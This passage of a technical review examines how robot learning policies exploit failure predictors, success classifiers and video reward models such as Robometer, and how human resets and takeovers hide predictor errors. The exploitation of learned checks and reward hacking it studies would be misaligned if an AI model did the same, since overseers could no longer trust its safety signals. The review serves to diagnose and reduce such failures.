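Alarms fall by three quarters, but violations triple. The task policy has improved, because it approaches danger 70 percent less often, but the predictor now misses 20 percent of those approaches, up from 2 percent. At the old rate, there would be 6 violations instead of 60.

A drop in the alarm rate alone therefore doesn't show that a robot is becoming safer. On the A1, recovery also became rarer during training, but Yang and colleagues counted falls separately. They found none in the two tasks where recovery declined most clearly or was already rare at the start.

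Researchers could test whether drift or exploitation caused the extra misses by training a second policy to the same skill without the predictor, then recording the predictor's scores on that policy without letting it intervene. If the predictor also misses 20 percent of dangerous approaches on the second policy, drift is the likely cause. If it misses only 5 percent, exploitation probably explains most of the increase. The test would be safest in simulation. It is imperfect because two equally skilled policies can still visit different states.

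Alarms can also become less reliable even when the predictor's error rates stay the same. Suppose the predictor catches 98 percent of dangerous approaches and raises 100 false alarms both before and after training. If training reduces the number of dangerous approaches from 1,000 to 300, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 91 percent (980 of 1,080) to 75 percent (294 of 394).

### Whose future the critic should predict

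When a safety critic predicts the future under the current task policy, the correct score changes with every policy update. Using a fixed policy for the prediction avoids this, although the critic can still make errors in unfamiliar states.

In their simulated navigation task, Wang and colleagues compared three ways to measure risk. One critic predicted the outcome if the robot moved at random, and another predicted the outcome under the recovery policy. The third measure was hand-coded and used only the distance to the nearest obstacle. The random-policy critic led to the most reward and the fewest violations, and the recovery-policy critic did worst on both.

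The random-policy critic's scores fell evenly with distance from an obstacle, while the other critic's scores were uneven. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distance measure did worse than the random-policy critic because it ignores the proposed action. However, the critic may not explain the whole difference, because the systems also used different recovery policies. One learned to lower the random-policy critic's score, and another learned to avoid collisions directly.

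The result may not apply to legged robots. A wheeled robot that moves at random usually stays near its starting point, so the critic's score is a reasonable measure of how close the robot is to danger. A humanoid that moves its joints at random will soon fall from almost any state, so a critic for that policy would raise constant alarms. The A1's learned critic had a similar problem, because it predicted the future under a policy whose objective was to fall.

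In SQRL, which Srinivasan and colleagues tested only in simulation, the critic instead predicts failures under the task policy with the critic's own filter switched on. They warn that data from early, unsafe policies would make the critic overestimate risk, because even a safe action looks dangerous if an unsafe one always follows it. They therefore train the critic on recent attempts. During pretraining, the robot also chooses actions that score just below the alarm threshold, where the critic's accuracy matters most.

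### Updating, freezing and refitting

Updating the predictor during training can correct for both drift and exploitation, but it corrects missed failures more readily than false alarms. A missed failure results in a violation, which can be used as a training example. The robot never carries out an action rejected by a false alarm, so there is usually no data to show that the action was safe. An updated predictor may therefore become more cautious over time.

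The predictor may also forget earlier failures. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues trained an agent that lost reward for entering the forbidden zone but was no longer blocked from it. Whenever the agent stopped visiting the zone, it forgot how bad the zone was and eventually went back. A predictor that trains mostly on recent, safe behaviour could forget in the same way. Keeping old failures in the training data would help, but it may bring back the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues describe.

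Freezing the predictor prevents forgetting and lets engineers test a single model thoroughly. But the predictor's mistakes also remain, so a policy that learns to exploit one can keep doing so. FARL's frozen world model is a partial exception because it simulates the current task policy.

Refitting the predictor to each new policy corrects for drift up to that point. This was quick for the running Go1 because He and colleagues could record the episodes in simulation. A robot that learns on hardware would need new failures for each refit, and its next policy update could make the predictor inaccurate again.

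### Training the critic to overestimate risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately train a critic to overestimate risk. They add an extra term to its usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here D is the recorded data, π is the current policy, Q is the critic's risk score and α sets the strength of the effect. Minimising this term lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose in the same states. If the policy moves towards an untested action because that action's score is too low, the term raises the score. The effect disappears when the policy's actions match the recorded ones. The term gives no direct protection in unfamiliar states because it uses only recorded states.

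During training, the robot samples up to 100 actions from its policy at each step and filters them much as SQRL does. The filter's threshold becomes stricter after a round with many failures.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on two navigation tasks, two pushing tasks with a Franka arm, and a walking task with a Laikago. Its failure rates were up to 50 percent lower than those of earlier methods, and its task performance was similar or better. A critic that used disagreement between several networks also reached almost zero failures, but later in training.

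Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw failures when they set the allowed failure rate to zero, which they attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. In their tests with different limits, the failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Li and colleagues trained their real arm for only 50 episodes per task, so a critic trained from scratch might still be unreliable when training ended. Training the critic on staged failures beforehand could reduce these early errors.

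The method also restricts how much the policy can change in one update, which slows drift. A theorem limits the new policy's chance of failure, but the limit includes a term for this change:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ is the largest allowed change, γ is the discount, and ε_C is the largest average difference in risk, in any state, between the new policy's actions and the old policy's. With a discount of 0.99 and a δ of 0.01, the term is 1,400 times ε_C. Even a difference of 0.001 would put the term above 1, which is too large to usefully bound a probability unless the critic's deliberate overestimate cancels it out. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it may not guarantee a low failure rate in practice.

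Uncertainty penalties use disagreement between networks to detect unfamiliar situations, so they mainly protect against drift. In Shithil and Liu's hardware tests, an uncertainty trigger reduced unsafe events while the arm was learning. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which a policy can then exploit. Wu, Tang and colleagues also found that their penalty could limit the reward, so they added a step that gradually reduces the uncertainty.

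### How real robots obtained false success signals

None of the hardware studies discussed so far reports how many failures its predictor missed at several stages of training. We also found no test of whether a real robot's policy had learned to exploit a failure predictor. The surgical arm had no collisions under the recovery policy, but that count covers whole training runs, so it doesn't show whether the critic got better or worse during training.

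The closest hardware evidence comes from success classifiers, neural networks that use camera images to classify whether a robot has completed its task. The policy receives reward when the classifier outputs success, so training pushes the policy towards behavior that the classifier mistakes for success. This setup is most similar to a score penalty, where a wrong score also increases reward directly. With switching, a missed failure adds no reward by itself, so the incentive to exploit predictor errors should be weaker.

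A simple classifier trained on examples of success and a fixed set of failures can wrongly report success when the policy reaches states unlike either. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a remedy called VICE, which retrains the classifier after each round of practice to distinguish the success examples from states the current policy has just visited. Any visited state that the classifier mistook for success then becomes a failure example.

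In simulation, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. It finished an average of 2.7 m from the goal with a fixed classifier and 0.6 m with VICE. But VICE treats the policy's real successes as failures too, so it needs many success examples to keep the classifier accurate.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a real Sawyer arm and had the robot ask a person for labels. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked whether it was one. Asking about the most uncertain images worked less well. An image with a low rating cannot be a false success, so the highest-rated images are the most useful to check.

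The person provided 80 success images per task and answered 25 to 75 questions during 1.5 to 4 hours of training. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task on the real arm | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

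The fixed classifier failed on every task, and exploitation is a likely reason. But the table gives only real successes, not how often the classifier labeled a failure as a success. The robot could also have failed because the classifier's output gave it too little guidance.

This remedy is harder to apply to failure predictors. A person can see from one image whether a mug is on a coaster, but usually can't tell whether a movement that the predictor rated as safe would have ended in a collision.

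### Errors that need no exploitation

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) tested success detectors for a real robot that folds socks. A hand-written detector misclassified about 20 percent of failures and about 20 percent of successes. A trained classifier was wrong about 15 percent of the time.

The effect of such errors depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a detector mislabels 20 percent of successes and 20 percent of failures. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the detector reports 8 real successes and 18 false ones. If the robot improves to 80 successes, the detector reports 64 real successes and 4 false ones. The share of reported successes that are false falls from 69 to 6 percent, although the detector has not changed. A rise in that share as the policy improves would therefore be a stronger sign of drift or exploitation than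 a fall.

When a robot learns from its own recorded successes, it also learns to imitate false successes, which are failures recorded as successes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested in simulation whether the robot's joint readings could reveal these failures. Real and false successes differed in speed by only about one part in a thousand, which a simulator can measure but a real robot's sensors would not.

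### A control that separates exploitation from drift

More recent systems use large pretrained models that judge a video of the robot against a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Robometer, on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.

Each attempt counted as a success, a wrong-drawer failure or another failure. The policies were trained in simulation, then run on a real Franka arm without further training. Each row of the table shows the results of 120 real trials.

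| Reward during training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score on edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate but nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures. Training on true completion, with the same starting policy and the same amount of practice, left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged, so practice alone doesn't explain the increase. The policy didn't have to reach unfamiliar states to exploit Robometer's errors, because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer sometimes and Robometer already gave those attempts high scores.

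In simulation, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Its overall accuracy was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. A failure predictor could look accurate for the same reason if most of its test failures were obvious.

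Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a simple rule. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. In simulation, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little.

Engineers can check this before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing the scores. The check correctly predicted the direction in all nine simulated studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A similar check could work for a failure predictor used as a score penalty, by testing whether missed failures score higher than the average attempt after the penalty is subtracted.

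The team edited the images in the last row of the table to correct Robometer's scores. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer. On the starting policy's attempts, wrong-drawer failures then averaged 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. This method needs no labels, only a simulator that can reset individual objects.

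Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a video model to resist exploitation and tested it on 40 tasks, in simulation and on a real arm. They compared each model's estimate of success with the true success. A high estimate with low true success indicates exploitation, while low values for both mean the reward was too weak to learn from. Policies trained on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly through exploitation, whereas those trained with SOLE-R1 failed more often because the reward was too weak.

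Schroeder and colleagues included attempts that went wrong in SOLE-R1's training data. In simulation, they added random movements to expert demonstrations, and they played parts of real videos backwards so that progress appeared to be undone. When they trained a version on expert demonstrations with only simple reversals, policies exploited its errors substantially more. They warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's remaining errors in unfamiliar situations, and that physical robots need separate safety limits and monitoring.

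## Human resets and interventions during training

While a robot learns, a person usually stays nearby to lift it after a fall, put objects back, stop dangerous movements or take over the controls. Before training starts, the same person may stage failures for the predictor to learn from. This work can make a failure predictor look more accurate than it is, and violation counts rarely reflect it.

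### How human help changes the count

If an operator stops an arm just before a collision that the predictor did not flag, no violation occurs, so the missed prediction is not counted. For example, if a predictor gives no alarm on 10 dangerous approaches and the operator stops the arm on 8, the study reports 2 violations, and the predictor appears to have missed 2 failures instead of 10. A takeover can also hide a late alarm or a failed recovery.

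Rescues can also make the predictor worse if it keeps learning during training. The 8 rescued approaches enter its data as dangerous states that ended safely, unless engineers label each rescue as a failure.

Violation totals also leave out failures staged before training, as they did for the surgical arm and FARL.

A reset cannot remove the violation that preceded it from the count, but it can prevent later ones. Someone who lifts a fallen robot will probably put it down in a standard pose in the middle of the floor, where the policy and the predictor have the most data. A robot that had to continue from where it fell, perhaps with a leg caught in a corner, would face harder situations. Putting a fallen object back in its usual spot has a similar effect.

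### Aborting when the way back looks doubtful

A robot that can undo its own actions needs fewer manual resets. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together in simulation. The task policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state.

The reset policy's value function also acts as a failure predictor. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the value is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. Before the robot takes an action proposed by the task policy, the algorithm checks this value. If it is below a threshold, the robot drops the action and the reset policy takes over. The design resembles a safety critic with a recovery policy, except that high values are good and the failure to avoid is getting stuck.

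The robot still gets stuck sometimes, so the algorithm requests a manual reset after the reset policy has failed N times in a row. In a task where an arm pushed a puck, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training.

The number of manual resets also depends on N. With N set to 1, the pushing task needed 64 percent fewer manual resets than ordinary training. Raising N to 4 cut the number by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. Some of the extra attempts succeed, but others only delay the request for help while the robot is stuck in a state where it learns nothing. A low reset count can therefore mean either that the robot rarely gets stuck or that it waits longer before asking for help.

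Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although having to replace a broken wine glass is worse than having to push a block back into reach.

### Legged robots that get up by themselves

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a real quadruped from scratch and named heavy dependence on manual resets as one of the main remaining problems. According to *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the robot needed about two hours and more than a hundred manual resets to learn to walk on flat ground.

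Ha and colleagues reduced that number on a Minitaur, a 7 kg quadruped with eight motors, by combining three methods:

- The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards with separate policies. Before each episode, a scheduler chose the direction that would take it towards the middle of the training area.
- A learned critic estimated how far the body would stay within tilt limits of 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. The algorithm used this estimate as a Lagrangian penalty, so the critic influenced training but never took control from the task policy.
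- After a fall, a hand-coded routine stood the robot up, which took more than 12 seconds.

On flat ground, the team trained the robot three times, for about 1.5 hours each. Two runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets. The team attributes most of this increase to the smaller training areas.

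The robot stood up by itself after falling, so training with zero manual resets could still include falls. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the safety constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes many training runs, which is impractical on a real robot.

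Ha and colleagues suggested learning the get-up routine as well. Smith, Kew and colleagues did this for a Unitree A1 in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021). They dropped a simulated robot from about half a metre in random orientations, rewarded it first for rolling upright and then for standing, and used the resulting policy on the real robot without further training. The policy was faster than the manufacturer's routine and more reliable on memory foam.

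The A1 then fine-tuned its walking policies on a lawn in less than two hours and on each of three indoor surfaces in less than 2.5 hours. The get-up policy succeeded every time, but Smith and colleagues do not report the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. They also do not report how often the robot fell or how often a person carried it back after it drifted out of the training area.

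This system had no failure predictor. The robot fell, got up and tried again, which works for a small quadruped that can survive many falls.

### Learning when to ask for help

A robot that cannot detect when it is stuck needs constant supervision. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise irreversible states, such as when a peg has fallen off the table. Their method, PAINT, penalises the policy for entering these states and requests a reset when the classifier estimates less than a 50 percent chance that the robot can still recover. They tested it only in simulation.

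The person who resets the robot also provides the classifier's labels. Once the robot enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first one. They check the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A recording of 25,000 steps needs about 15 checks.

In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. A real arm running at 10 steps per second would need a reset about every 42 minutes. But Xie and colleagues ran their experiments for up to about three million steps, which would take more than 80 hours at that speed.

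If the classifier mistakes a stuck state for a recoverable one, the robot does not request help and may waste a long time. These missed requests can make a robot with a poor classifier seem to need less help. A comparison method that could not request early resets used only 10 resets on these tasks but made no meaningful progress.

### Taking over the controls

More recent systems for robot arms use human help throughout training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the arm and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The algorithm adds the operator's movements to the training data, and the policy learns from them by reinforcement learning.

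In most tasks, the operator predicts failures, triggers the interventions and performs the recoveries. They take over when the arm is heading for an "unrecoverable or undesirable state" or stops making progress. Luo and colleagues do not report how many takeovers were made for each reason, so the results don't show how often the operator prevented damage.

HIL-SERL learned tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a car dashboard, mostly in 1 to 2.5 hours each, although fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each individual task. Without human corrections, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, success fell to 48 percent on the memory card and to zero on the dashboard, but stayed at 100 percent on flipping an object in a pan.

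Luo and colleagues measure human help by the intervention rate, the share of time steps under human control. This rate fell to zero by the end of training in the tasks they plotted. They also advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the value function overestimate returns early in training. A safety critic could underestimate the risk of failure for a similar reason if an operator rescued the robot from every dangerous state.

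Several methods from 2026 try to get more out of each takeover or to replace it:

- *ReF-HIL* (2026) applies a correction to up to ten of the robot's own actions immediately before each takeover.
- *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward.
- *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that HIL-SERL needs continuous human intervention, and automates interventions for situations such as exploring near an obstacle where the arm might collide or get stuck.

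Intervention rates from different studies are not always comparable. *ReF-HIL* averages the rates of individual episodes, while other studies divide the number of human-controlled steps by the total number of steps. If a person controls all of a 10-step episode and none of a 90-step episode, the first method gives 50 percent and the second gives 10 percent.

### A learned trigger for slow progress

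Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added a learned trigger and recovery policy to HIL-SERL. Their trigger uses a model that estimates progress V, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. It then calculates how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected 0.005 per step:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

Here ΔV is the change in V over one step, and the factor 0.9 gives less weight to older steps. If V has been stuck at 0.4 for eight steps, R is 0.6 × 0.005 × 5.7, or about 0.017. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step, R is negative. The recovery policy takes over when a network's prediction of R reaches zero, which corresponds to weighted average progress of at most 0.5 percent of the task per step. For comparison, a successful memory-card insertion that took 42 steps averaged about 2.4 percent per step.

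When the trigger fires, the system searches its memory for a similar past situation and retrieves a later, better state from the same attempt. The recovery policy then steers the arm towards that state.

The team compared the methods on five tasks with a UR7e arm. For the third row, they added their own version of FARL's predictor and recovery policy.

| Method on the real arm | Average success | Steps under human control |
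|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| HIL-SERL with a version of FARL | 77% | 24.6% |

The comparison with FARL provides little evidence about world models, because the team's version of FARL predicted failures with an image classifier instead of a world model. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.33 on the memory card task and 0.25 on towel folding.

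UniIntervene's trigger had an F1 score of 0.88 on the two tasks the team used to test the system's components. But the labels came from rules that flagged flat or falling stretches in the estimated progress, so the score measures how well the trigger matches those rules, not how well it predicts real failures.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated progress estimate can trigger recovery too early or too late, though they do not report how often this happened. Because the trigger detects slow progress rather than danger, an arm that moved steadily towards its goal while heading for a collision might never set it off. In these experiments, the operator remained responsible for unsafe situations.

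At the lower intervention rate, the operator would steer for about 9 minutes in an hour of robot movement instead of 21, but would still need to watch for the whole hour. The recovery memory comes from earlier attempts, including some where people intervened, and the 14.6 percent does not include that earlier work.

### From 87.5 percent to zero in four rounds

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets one operator look after four robot stations. A large vision-language model monitors the camera images to detect when a robot needs help. A learned recovery policy then tries to fix the scene, for example by standing a fallen tile upright. If the policy has not learned the right fix or its attempt fails, the operator demonstrates a fix.

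Unlike HIL-SERL, Recova does not use reinforcement learning. The task policy imitates its own successful attempts and the operator's demonstrations, and the recovery policy learns from demonstrated and successful repairs. An AI agent practises failures in a simulated copy of the workstation, which reduces the need to stage them on the real robot.

The model detects failures after they happen instead of predicting them. It checks for failures every 10 seconds and takes a median of 4.5 seconds to respond, so a failure could go unnoticed for more than 14 seconds. That delay is short enough for dealing with a fallen tile but too long to prevent breakage.

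On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in 7 of 8 episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of 7 in the fourth. If the true takeover rate had not changed, a drop this large would occur by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But with only seven episodes in the fourth round, the true rate in that round could still be as high as 35 percent at 95 percent confidence.

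These rates exclude episodes that the operator discarded. Including one discarded episode with a takeover would raise the fourth-round rate from zero to 12.5 percent. The operator could also pause the robot and adjust the scene by hand without recording a demonstration, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether this counts as a takeover.

### Counting the human effort

The studies by Ha and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues report enough to calculate how often the robots needed human help. In the study by Ha and colleagues, the Minitaur's three runs on flat ground needed two manual resets in about 4.5 hours, or 0.4 per robot-hour. If the 20 to 30 resets apply to each of the harder surfaces, the rates were 3.6 to 5.5 per hour on the mattress and 4.4 to 6.7 on the doormats. The earlier system they used for comparison needed more than 50 per hour.

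Automatic resets spare the operator the work of standing the robot up, but the motors and legs still absorb every fall. If the real Minitaur fell about 40 times per run, as it did in simulation, it stood itself up about 27 times per hour. Each recovery lasts at least 12 seconds, so recoveries would take at least 8 minutes of a 90-minute run.

Recova's usable figures come from a later session in which four stations ran for 14 minutes. The task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, so a person took over in at most nine of the episodes counted, or about 10 per station-hour. Human control took up 11 percent of the combined station time, or about 6 of 56 minutes. A single operator looked after all four stations, so this was 44 percent of the operator's 14 minutes, assuming the operator controlled one station at a time.

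HIL-SERL's intervention rate also does not count resets. Its memory-card policy trained for 1.5 hours on 32,000 steps, in episodes of at most 100 steps, so there were at least 320 episodes. A script moved the arm back after each one, at least 213 times per hour. A person did the resets for the cable-clipping task. The 1.25 hours of training on that task would have required about 200 resets at the rate implied by the same team's USB task.

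The table shows how the totals change when they include work that the main figure omits.

| Study | Main figure | Also included | Fuller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, flat ground | 0.4 manual resets per hour | Automatic get-ups, at the simulated fall rate | About 27 resets per hour |
| Luo and colleagues, memory card | 0% human control by the end | Scripted resets | At least 213 resets per hour |
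| Liu and colleagues, later session | 11% of station time | One operator for four stations | 44% of operator time |
| Xie and colleagues, mug task in simulation | 80 resets | Labels from a person | 1,101 human actions |

Preparing for training also takes human effort. For the memory card task, the operator recorded 20 demonstrations, plus the equivalent of about 10 more to train the network that recognises success. This is a small number compared with the more than 300 training episodes. FARL's operator recorded 40 to 80 trajectories per task to prepare for only 50 episodes, so preparation made up a much larger share of the human effort.

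Battery changes also need a person. Smith and colleagues include the time for battery changes and robot malfunctions in their training times, but they don't say how many of either occurred. If a two-hour session needed two battery changes, that would be one per hour, more than twice the Minitaur's rate of manual resets on flat ground. The Minitaur got its power through a cable, so it needed no battery changes, but the team had to build a swinging overhead rod to stop the cable from tangling.

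The fall rate also depends on which hours are counted. In the two-leg balance task, Yang and colleagues' A1 robot fell 8.6 times per hour of data collection but 2.1 times per hour of total robot time, because the total includes walking back to the start.

### Supervision as part of the method

Expensive hardware is a good reason to keep a person beside the robot during training. A bad fall can disable a full-scale humanoid, so few teams would let one learn unattended. Someone who is already watching can press a stop button with little extra effort. Human corrections can also teach the robot tasks that it fails to learn without them, such as dashboard assembly in HIL-SERL.

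If a person is needed to keep the robot safe, that person is part of the method. The violation count then reflects the combined performance of the policy, the predictor and the operator, and a team that copies only the policy and predictor may see more failures. Studies should report who supervised the robot and for how long, along with the number of resets, takeovers and discarded episodes.

For failure predictors, the most useful extra information to record would be whether an alarm sounded before each human stop or takeover. In the earlier example, the record would show two violations and eight takeovers, all without an alarm. This would mean the predictor missed between two and ten failures, since operators sometimes stop movements that would have been harmless.
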